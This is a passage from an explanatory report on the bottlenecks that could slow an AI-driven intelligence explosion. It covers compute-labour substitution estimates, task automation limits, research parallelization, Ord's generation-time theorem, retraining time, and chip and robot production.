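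This baseline version gave an estimate of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. As computing power got cheaper, companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. On this estimate, labour can easily replace computing power, so a shortage of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion.

The baseline treats all computing power alike, but researchers may learn little about a huge model from testing a tiny one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried another version, in which useful experiments must grow with the company's leading models. This version counts near-frontier experiments by dividing research compute by the compute used to train those models. Each such experiment became more expensive over the decade because models grew faster than chips got cheaper. Its price rose faster than wages, yet companies shifted their spending from staff towards compute, as buyers do when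 they have no substitute for what they are buying.

In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grows. Better algorithms improve the experiments and the leading model by the same factor, so they would not increase that number, and a software intelligence explosion would fail.

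The data are too poor to choose between the two versions with confidence. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations, and their staff numbers did not separate researchers from people in operations or sales. They also lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 percent of research and development compute and final training runs took 10 percent.

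The estimate of σ would not change if the ratio were wrong but constant, but it would if the ratio drifted over the years. Drift would most distort the frontier version, where the assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments identical in every observation. The baseline version is sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, its σ fell below the threshold, to 0.89. The frontier estimates stayed between −0.77 and 0.13 in every check.

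Whitfill and Wu note that the baseline has the better data. They also note that if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed σ. Adding it changed σ completely. This is some reason to think the size of experiments matters, though Cunningham and colleagues now describe the findings as inconclusive.

### Whether smaller and better experiments would be enough

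Before these estimates existed, sceptics used values of σ from other industries. One estimate for US manufacturing is 0.7, which would cap the speed-up at five or six times no matter how many researchers a company added. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that such figures are a poor guide to AI. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was six times.

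Able researchers could also get more out of the same chips by choosing experiments more carefully, stopping unpromising ones early, writing faster code and testing ideas on smaller models. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, as Eth and Davidson assumed when they estimated r. On this view, research is limited by the number of experiments, which can grow while the hardware stays fixed.

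Sceptics answer that only near-frontier experiments count, such as those using at least 1 percent of a company's computing power, and that better algorithms cannot increase their number. Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen a lot over the past decade. If progress had depended on them, it should have slowed, and it did not. This is strong evidence against a σ of zero for near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence that small experiments would be enough during a software intelligence explosion, because the total computing power available for them grew every year during that decade and would stop growing during the explosion.

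The remaining question is whether what works in a small model also works in a large one. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, calls this a key crux of the debate. A single small test can miss a lot, as the transformer's growing advantage at larger scales shows. Researchers can instead train models at several small sizes and extend the trend, but even when the tests are well designed, the prediction becomes less reliable the further they extrapolate.

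Sceptics also point out that once researchers have designed every experiment to be as informative as possible, later ideas will still take more experiments to find, and a company with fixed hardware cannot run more of them. Forethought accepts that this happens eventually, but expects a company to make a lot of progress first, partly because several routes to better AI, such as giving models better tools or generating training data, may need few large experiments. Progress would continue if even one of those routes kept working.

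Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. It bases this on intuition about how much an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could speed up software progress. A limit of ten times seems implausibly low to Forethought, and even 30 times seems too low. Forethought admits that a sceptic could accept a low limit.

Forethought also says that a σ in this range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but the table suggests that it matters sooner. With a thousand times the labour, research runs 32 times as fast if σ is 1 but only 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83. Overall, Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite the bottleneck, effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware.

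Companies could answer much of this question themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much labour and experimental compute research teams get, then comparing their progress. Because this is expensive, they also suggest using AI labour instead of people. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill also call for assigning compute budgets at random.

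### Tasks that only people can do

Suppose a company had all the computing power it wanted, but every research project required ten equal tasks and AI could do only nine of them. All the human researchers would move to the tenth task. They would finish it ten times as often, so research could become at most ten times as fast, even if AI did the other nine tasks instantly. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the activities that improve least come to limit overall progress.

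The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied this problem for the whole economy in 2017. According to Tadepalli, they emphasised that explosive growth requires full automation, because rapid progress in some tasks cannot sustain growth while essential tasks lag behind. Charles Jones returned to the subject in 2026 with Christopher Tonetti, in a paper whose title describes how "weak links" tame the growth explosion.

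The limit depends on how well extra work on automated tasks can make up for too little work on the others. Tadepalli gives a formula for it. If L is the number of human researchers, α the share of tasks that AI can do and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks, research can never exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

The σ in this formula is for substitution between research tasks, so it can differ from the σ for substitution between labour and experimental compute. The table shows how much more research the same people could do with AI than without it.

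| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if σ is 0 | Limit if σ is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

The limit on research speed rises as people do fewer of the tasks, so research can speed up enormously while people still do some of it. But each improvement in AI takes more research than the last. If the human share of tasks shrinks too slowly, the research needed for each improvement grows faster than the limit, and progress slows even as people do less of the work.

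### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli, who works at the research centre GovAI, objects that the Jones model treats any good researcher as worth some number of weaker ones. Taken literally, that means enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model, built in October 2026, therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks.

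Greater AI capability and greater efficiency cannot substitute for each other. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough computers to do the work of 900 more. If AI learned to do every task, the company would still have the equivalent of only 1,000 researchers, because the same computers would have to cover more tasks. It would need better efficiency to add artificial workers. But if efficiency rises without capability, the company gets more artificial workers only for the tasks AI can already do, and its 100 people limit progress on the rest.

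In the model, a rise of 1 percent in the level of AI technology raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the share of human-only tasks by μ percent. With staff and chips fixed, an explosion requires both

λη > β

λμ > (1 − σ)β

Tadepalli rewrites each condition as a return that must exceed 1. The efficiency return, λη/β, is r applied to the cost of running AI. The capability return, λμ/((1−σ)β), is how many times the limit set by human tasks doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

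#### Estimating the returns

For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of staff at leading companies. Efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year, based on a weighted average of four studies. Half of the weight goes to a study of openly available models, in which the computation needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year. The other three studies concern training, and their estimates range from 9 percent a year, for gains that do not depend on scale, to 2.7-fold. Staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. Converted into continuous growth rates, the two figures are 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for staff, which gives a ratio of 1.07.

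Capability is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. The calculation has four steps:

1. Since 2023 the time horizon of leading models has doubled about every 131 days.
2. Better software accounts for about 46 percent of that growth. The rest came from larger training runs, so Tadepalli leaves it out.
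3. In METR's records of how long people take over tasks, much of the working time belongs to long tasks. Tadepalli estimates from the pattern that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work.
4. Combining these figures with the growth in staff and a σ of 0.61, taken from Epoch AI's model of automation, gives a capability return of 3.45.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates.

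| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both together | | | 49% |

An explosion occurred in 49 percent of the simulations. In another 37 percent, capability rose fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to cover a noisy and inconsistent literature.

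Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 percent. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, but 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest growth did. If the efficiency of running AI grew sixfold a year, as one estimate suggests training efficiency does, the efficiency return would be about 2.1. If research effort included experimental compute as well as staff, the return would fall to about 0.8.

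#### How much the result can support

The capability return looks comfortably high, and it doesn't depend much on σ. Even if tasks could not substitute for one another at all, the central estimate would be about 1.35. The return depends much more on whether METR's tasks resemble real research. Tadepalli fitted the pattern for long tasks to only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. The model also assumes that AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it, but a short decision about which project to pursue could be harder to automate than a week of programming.

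The model leaves out experimental compute, so a company could meet both of Tadepalli's conditions and still have too little compute for its experiments, as it would in Whitfill and Wu's frontier version. The model is also biased against an explosion in one respect, because AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as an efficiency gain on that one task. Some forecasters expect such judgement to drive an explosion.

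To avoid modelling each bottleneck separately, Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research a company gets done when its AI gains one point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. By their rough calculation, acceleration sustains itself if each point adds at least 15 percent to the research done. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8, and staff at Anthropic reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. Even if that were accurate and AI had made no difference to productivity in February 2025, the gain would be about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to keep rising.

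In a note for METR (2026), two of the same researchers added that they found no overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Frictions inside laboratories

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and has helped train open language models, thinks AI will be slowest to take over the parts of research that matter most. In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to its own development but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. Lambert applies Paul Allen's complexity brake to language models, which become more complicated to build as they improve.

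Much of the argument is about what kind of research AI can automate. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as how well a model predicts text, but a better score does not always make a model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says that over 90 percent of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without making the model worse at something else. AutoML, software that searches automatically for better model designs, is a discouraging precedent. Many people were excited about it during Lambert's doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but it never changed Lambert's job.

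In an earlier Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*, Lambert describes how his team, while training a model called Tülu 3, found that a small set of artificial instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that researchers could not have reached by steadily raising a score. The need for luck is a weak obstacle for automated researchers, because a company that runs far more trials will also make more lucky finds, as long as it has enough computing power and some way to notice them.

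Office politics also affects how much computing power automated research gets, because people decide which projects receive it. In 2025 Lambert thought companies were unlikely to give AI researchers free rein over billions of dollars' worth, but considers this a minor friction by itself. Companies have since given AI more access to at least some of their computers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That is still far from letting the agents decide on the largest training runs.

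Lambert's 2025 essay criticised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes many times faster within a few years. A reader who expects a rapid explosion pointed out in a reply that the scenario has only a fivefold speed-up from AI that automates programming, and the reader personally expected about threefold. The larger speed-ups come later, from AI that beats the best people at all of AI research, including messy work with data. The frictions Lambert describes affect systems that have not reached that level, so they are better evidence about when an explosion might start than about how fast it would go.

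Recent systems have improved at some of the judgement Lambert has in mind. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models. But making a given decision well is easier than thinking of a new approach, and Lambert doubts that current methods will produce the new approaches that large advances require.

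Lambert's biggest concern is that a company cannot usefully direct thousands of agents at one problem. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people can organise 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. AI managers could assign the tasks instead, but Lambert expects them to have the same difficulty before long, because agents built on similar models tend to come up with similar solutions, and each additional agent adds less.

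## Steps that cannot be done at the same time

Lambert doubts that anyone can usefully direct thousands of agents at one problem. The economist Phil Trammell raises a more general version of this worry in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He argues that standard growth models let research go arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers, which is implausible because some steps have to wait for others.

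In the Jones model, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by the same factor whether there are ten of them or ten billion. The stepping-on-toes effect makes this factor smaller but leaves it above one. If λ is 0.5, for example, a trillion times as many researchers would make progress a million times as fast, completing a year's worth in about half a minute.

Trammell's counterexample is a company that wants its factory to make robots faster or more cheaply. The factory's productivity will not double in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join the project, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A company that doubles all its inputs can at least build a second identical factory and double its output, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work only produces another copy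 of the same blueprint.

### Parallelization technology

Trammell calls the missing ingredient "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at the same time. In the robot factory, it could be a simulator accurate enough for engineers to test many changes at once. In AI research, it includes software that coordinates teams of agents.

Useful research effort is then the number of researchers or the number that current tools can keep busy, whichever is smaller. If a company has a million artificial researchers but tools for only 10,000, the other 990,000 add nothing until the tools improve. Improving the tools is a research problem too, with the same limit on how many researchers can help.

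No company could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once. Even if each weight could only be a 0 or a 1, a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, a number about three trillion digits long. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and good choices depend on earlier results. Each experiment also takes time, because training adjusts the weights over and over, and each adjustment starts from the result of the previous one. More chips allow more experiments at the same time, but they can shorten a single experiment only up to a point. Shortening it further takes other advances, such as faster chips.

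Coordination is the other difficulty. A million researchers are useful only if they make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Trammell expects a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together when machines replace people, because copies of an AI system can share what they know.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff was more optimistic in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He expected a machine with n times the capacity to do much more than n times the science, because its parts could share everything, while scientists communicate mostly in words, which convey little of what they are thinking. That may be true of a single well-integrated machine, but today's agents are separate copies with similar biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein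 and one Bohr. He expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually, because artificial networks are much easier to change than brains.

#### Three possible outcomes

Suppose that r is above 1, so that the Jones model predicts an explosion on fixed hardware. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows. The limit never matters, and the usual prediction holds.
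2. It improves more slowly than the workforce grows, but fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research. There is still an explosion, but a slower one.
3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

In Trammell's model, better coordination does not produce an explosion if r is below 1. Existing estimates of r are therefore still informative, but an r above 1 is no longer enough for an explosion.

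The Jones model gives a rough idea of how much the cases differ. The table uses λ = 1 and r = 1.39, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months, and assumes the company already has as many researchers as it can coordinate. Its workforce doubles with every doubling of software quality. The rows differ in how fast the company's limit on the number of researchers it can coordinate rises. The last row adds a case in which coordination improves too slowly to sustain even steady growth.

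| Growth in the number of useful researchers per doubling of software | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 82% | 21 months | 23 months |
| 1.8-fold | 91% | 29 months | about 4 years |
| 1.65-fold | 100% | 40 months | never |
| 1.41-fold | 116% | nearly 7 years | never |

If the company can coordinate only 1.8 times as many researchers after each doubling, instead of twice as many, the tenfold speed-up takes about twice as long.

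Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually kept up with the growth of the workforce, and that a shortage of researchers mattered more. But past workforces grew slowly. Chipmakers had about a decade to learn how to organise each doubling of their staff, while an AI company might have a few months. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, partly because AI can speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of researchers. For instance, individual AI systems could improve much faster than people at choosing experiments.

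#### An experiment with teams of agents

Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem and seeing how far each gets in a fixed time. His example is making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficient to train. At some team size, extra agents would mostly duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. Researchers could then improve the agents' coordination tools and measure how much that team size changes.

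The experiment has to distinguish the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem. A larger team reaches the hard ideas sooner, so its results per agent would fall even if no agents duplicated work. One solution is to compare teams that do the same total amount of work, such as 1,000 agents working for one day and 100 agents working for ten. If the smaller team gets further, working in parallel is less efficient for reasons other than rising difficulty.

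### Generation time

Even perfectly coordinated researchers have to wait for the next AI system before they can benefit from it. Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear reactions. In his August 2026 paper, he argues that the generation time largely determines whether growth can be singular, which means reaching infinity at a finite date.

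#### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

Ord starts from a simplified version of a model in Solomonoff's 1985 paper. In this model, computers double in speed every two years while people do the research. Then AI researchers that run on those computers take over, and each doubling in speed halves the time to the next. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, the same schedule that Chalmers took from Yudkowsky, so infinitely many occur within 4 years.

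Solomonoff's own version was less abrupt. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that it would halve in two years once artificial computer scientists had doubled the size of the field. If one year's budget could buy machines equal to the whole human field at the starting prices, his equations reached infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget they took 11.1 years, and with a hundredth they took 21.5. He wrote that such infinities usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, but he thought the field would very likely expand a hundredfold within 11 years.

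In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec tested how far the assumptions could be weakened. In his model, computers produce knowledge at a rate that depends on their power. If computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is only exponential. If it rises with the square of knowledge, growth reaches infinity in a finite time. This surprised him because squaring seemed like a mild assumption.

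In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) found that growth reaches infinity in finite time if the rate of progress rises with any power of the current level above 1, even 1.001, although that date may be very far away. He also found that if the rate of progress is x(1 + log x), where x is the current level, growth outpaces every exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time.

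#### Ord's growth exponent

Recent economic models of an intelligence explosion mostly use the simple power law

dA/dt = kA^g

where A is the quality of the software, k is a constant and g is the growth exponent. Ord writes the exponent as r, but it differs from r as economists use it for returns to research effort. In the Jones model with full automation and fixed hardware, the two are

g = 1 + λ − β

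r = λ/β

Both r and g are above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, so either one shows whether progress accelerates, but their values can differ. In Chan and colleagues' example, with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, both happen to be 1.39. Halving λ and β lowers g to about 1.2 but leaves r unchanged.

Under the power law, if the growth rate rises at all, A reaches infinity in a finite time. If g is 2, k is 1 per year and A starts at 1, this takes exactly one year. Ord objects that every gain in this equation feeds back into research instantly.

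#### Why a fixed generation time prevents singular growth

Suppose the loop takes a year instead, and each year A increases by A². The formula for the gain is the same as before, but A's yearly values are now 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. After one year, when the continuous version has reached infinity, A has only doubled. It later grows extremely fast, but it is always finite.

If each generation takes a fixed amount of time, the total gain by any given date is finite, whatever formula determines the gain per generation. This is because only a finite number of generations fit before that date, and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the generation time varies but never falls below some minimum, such as a week or a second.

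Microphone feedback is an example of a loop with a delay. If the microphone is 30 metres from the speaker, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps. Continuous equations describe this well because the steps are short, but they are less suitable for an AI loop whose steps last months.

A company keeps improving its software while it waits for a new model, so Ord also checks a continuous version, in which the current rate of progress depends on how good the AI was a fixed time ago. In this version too, growth can outpace every exponential, but it cannot become infinite in a finite time.

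#### The theorem

Singular growth is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. The table shows how long many rounds take when the first takes one year.

| Length of round n, in years | 10 rounds | 1,000 rounds | A million rounds | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 million | never |
| 1/n | 2.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | never |
| 1/n² | 1.55 | 1.644 | 1.645 | 1.645 |
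| Half the round before | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In the row for 1/n, the rounds become as short as anyone likes, but their total length still grows without limit. Ord writes Tₙ for the length of round n and ΔAₙ for the amount that the round adds to A. His theorem says that

A has a singularity if and only if ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite.

Infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, which Ord calls the Zeno condition, after the philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps. The gains from those rounds must also add up to more than any finite amount, which he calls the boundlessness condition. Enormous gains cannot make up for rounds that don't shorten quickly enough. If the rounds do shorten quickly enough, the gains don't have to grow, and adding 1 per round forever is enough.

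The doubling time, a more common measure, does not capture this difference. A loop that doubles A in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples A in two seconds. If each trip around the loop takes a year but brings ever larger gains, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at a year, and A does not become infinite in a finite time.

### Growth without a singularity

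Ord's result rules out only growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. Growth that stays finite can still be much faster over any period that matters. Two of his examples show this, with A starting at 1 and time measured in years.

- In one loop, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The rounds do not shorten fast enough, so growth is not singular. After four rounds, or about two years, A is a number with 620 digits.
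- In the other, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A. Growth is singular, but after two years A has risen only to about 3, and it does not reach infinity for about a century.

Almost anyone would prefer to live through the scenario with the singularity. In a less extreme case, a system improves by 10 percent in its first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third and so on. It would improve about 310-fold in a year, but Ord shows that this pattern never leads to a singularity either.

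Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous. He finds it plausible that the generation time will fall as machines take over the research, and that growth will be faster than exponential while it falls. Once the generation time can't get any shorter, growth would become exponential at a much higher rate than before, then level off as AI nears some limit. If the generation time fell from a year to a month and each generation brought the same percentage gain as before, progress would become 12 times as fast, which would count as an intelligence explosion even without a mathematical singularity.

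In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, stressing the "probably". The theorem is a small part of the case for that view, since few people expected a true infinity. It is a stronger objection to forecasts that take their date from the point where an equation becomes infinite, because the last and steepest part of the curve depends on loops that take almost no time.

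Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period can't establish whether growth is singular, because the theorem depends on every later round. A loop may look weak for a while and later become explosive, or the reverse. A measure can also reach infinity without the AI becoming as capable as a person at everything. For example, if a system's error rate on one kind of task falls to zero, the average time between its mistakes on that task goes to infinity. METR's time horizons could reach infinity in a similar way.

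### How long training takes

Ord's examples of loops in AI research range in length from decades for a new method of printing chips, to months for a better way of pre-training, to seconds for changes to a scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). The short loops improve only a small part of the system. An agent that kept rewriting its own scaffold would probably soon run out of useful changes unless something else improved the model.

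For software, the longest unavoidable step seems to be training a new model, which can take three months or more. Epoch AI analysed 38 leading language models released since 2020 and found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much unavoidable steps like this would slow progress.

A training run can be too long, because a company that starts later can use better algorithms and chips. In a simple version of this trade-off, the best length is 1 divided by the combined growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and computing power per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that computing power per dollar grows 1.35-fold. These are continuous rates of 1.10 and 0.30 a year, so the best length is 1 / 1.40, or 0.71 years (about 8.6 months). Epoch AI expected training runs to reach that length around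 2027.

The same trade-off would shorten training during an intelligence explosion. If algorithms improved ten times as fast on fixed hardware, the best length for a training run would be 1/11 of a year, or about 33 days. A one-month run does only a third of the computation of a three-month run on the same chips, but at that pace better algorithms would make up the difference in about five weeks. The current length of training runs is therefore a poor guide to the shortest useful length. The current length matters more at the start, before the company has had time to adjust.

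### Whether retraining would block acceleration

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, concludes that retraining would slow acceleration but not stop it. The basic calculation treats each cycle as two steps, improving the software and then training a new model:

1. Without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles.
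2. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company also has to halve its training time.
3. It can do that with one more doubling of training efficiency, by training an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time.
4. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

Retraining matters more if acceleration would otherwise be very fast. If one doubling of software would double the pace without retraining, two doublings would be needed with it.

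Forethought also simulated a company that has just automated its research. With a constant workforce, its software would double in about a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. In the version with retraining, the company uses half of the computing power that trained the first automated researcher to find better algorithms, and the other half for continual retraining. The table shows how many months it takes for software to become infinite in the model.

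| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run took 30 days | First training run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the simulation, retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long if the training run starts at 100 days, a much larger delay than the 20 percent in the basic calculation. Forethought attributes the difference to timing. The basic calculation assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as AI speeds up research, so the runs are already short when automation is complete. The simulation assumes that automation happens suddenly, while training runs are still long. Companies are automating research gradually, which supports the smaller estimate, but Epoch AI found that training runs have been getting longer, which supports the larger one.

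Both calculations also assume that a company can turn any gain in efficiency into shorter training. It can if the gain reduces the number of successive adjustments to the model's weights. If a new method needs the same number of adjustments but less computation for each, training gets shorter only if the chips can carry out each adjustment faster. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could slow an explosion much more if training cannot be spread over chips well enough.

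The simulation reaches infinity only because it retrains the AI continuously, with no minimum generation time. Ord's theorem shows that any minimum would prevent it from reaching infinity. The months in the table are therefore best used to compare cases, not to forecast when an explosion would finish.

### Improving a model without starting again

A company can also improve a model without training a new one, by fine-tuning it, giving it better tools or making it cheaper to run. Forethought left these gains out of the version with retraining, but says they could allow a very fast explosion if they are large enough. Chan and colleagues mention them as a possible way around long training runs, though they say it is unclear how far such improvements can go.

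Kaplan's figures for Claude Sonnet suggest that such gains can be substantial, since three successive versions improved on Anthropic's capability index though their pre-training loss was almost the same. But later training also has steps that must happen in order. In reinforcement learning, a model has to finish a task before it can learn from the result, so if a task takes a day, each round of feedback takes at least a day. As developers train models on longer projects, this training could get slower unless the models also work faster.

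If all progress came from new models and each took three months, a company would have four generations a year. To fit ten years of progress into one year, each generation would have to bring two and a half years' worth at today's pace. With monthly generations, each would have to bring ten months' worth. Outsiders can't tell which generation time is closer to what companies could achieve. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning.

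## Slow experiments in chips, biology and other physical sciences

Software improvements eventually run out on a fixed stock of chips. After that, AI can keep improving only with better chips, more factories to make them and more electricity to run them. Engineers have to make and test each new generation of chips, and builders have to put up the factories and power stations. An intelligence explosion that began in software could therefore slow to the pace of physical research and construction.

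### The chip technology and chip production loops

Davidson and colleagues estimated the chance that each feedback loop would accelerate without help from the others.

| Loop | Estimate of r | Chance that it accelerates alone |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | around 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% |
| Better chip technology | comfortably above 1 | 65% |
| More chip production | robustly above 1 | 80% |

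The estimate for chip technology comes from a series of adjustments:

1. The historical record gives an r of about 5 when all the inputs to hardware research grow together.
2. Davidson and colleagues assume that human thinking makes up 60 percent of those inputs, which lowers r to about 3.
3. Better chips also allow companies to train more capable models, which might double r to 6.
4. Researchers will have used up some of the easier improvements by then, which brings r down to perhaps 4.
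5. Experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits, so r should be lower still, by an amount that Davidson and colleagues do not specify.

If r were close to 4, acceleration would be almost certain. Odds of 65 percent therefore imply a lot of doubt about the adjustments.

The loops also strengthen one another. Davidson and colleagues add the loops' r values because software and hardware gains multiply. If r were 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chip technology, each loop would slow down by itself, but together they would have an r of 1.2 and accelerate.

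Chip production has the highest odds because robots could build more robots. If twice as many robots build twice as many factories and machines, r is already 1, and any improvement in the robots raises it above 1. But this loop could still be slow even as it accelerates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that a power station or high-tech factory takes about one to three years to build, not counting permit delays. Tesla's factory in Shanghai took ten months. In the paper's example, automated factories can copy themselves in two years, and three quarters of them do, so the number of factories grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles about every two and a half. Construction would have to get much faster before this loop could compress years of progress into months.

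MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robot production to grow quickly, partly because robots would be so profitable. A $100,000 robot that works five times the hours of someone earning $50,000 a year does work worth $250,000 a year. After $25,000 in annual running costs, it pays for itself in less than six months. Investors would then buy robots as fast as factories could make them, but the calculation does not show how fast that is. MacAskill and Moorhouse use fruit flies, which can double their total mass in less than a week, as a guide to what physics allows, but making more robots also requires manufacturing advanced chips.

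### Jones's model of AI in research

Benjamin Jones, the economist who described the burden of knowledge, models how much AI could speed up any field in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025). In this model, which divides research into tasks, the speed-up depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks act as bottlenecks. Lower values of the parameter θ mean stronger bottlenecks, and a θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.5.

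Suppose a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines and materials and two thirds on people, roughly the average in official statistics. AI then makes the machines infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, so those tasks cost nothing and the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the human tasks. If research needed all its tasks in fixed proportions, progress would be 1.5 times as fast. With θ at −1, extra machine work can partly make up for scarce human work, and progress would be 1.5 squared, or 2.25, times as fast.

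Even that figure is too high, because much of the machine budget pays for buildings, microscopes, particle accelerators and other things that better AI does not replace. If AI perfects only half of the machine tasks, five sixths of the original costs remain, and the gain is 1.2 squared, or 1.44.

Progress gets much faster only if AI also takes over tasks from people. The table shows the limits when θ is −1 and AI is infinitely productive at everything it does. The middle column follows Jones's formula, and the last column extends it to a laboratory that still spends half of its machine budget on things AI cannot improve.

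| Share of human tasks AI takes over | Limit if AI perfects all machine tasks | Limit if it perfects half of them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.44 times |
| 25 percent | 4 times | 2.25 times |
| 50 percent | 9 times | 4 times |
| 80 percent | 56 times | 11 times |
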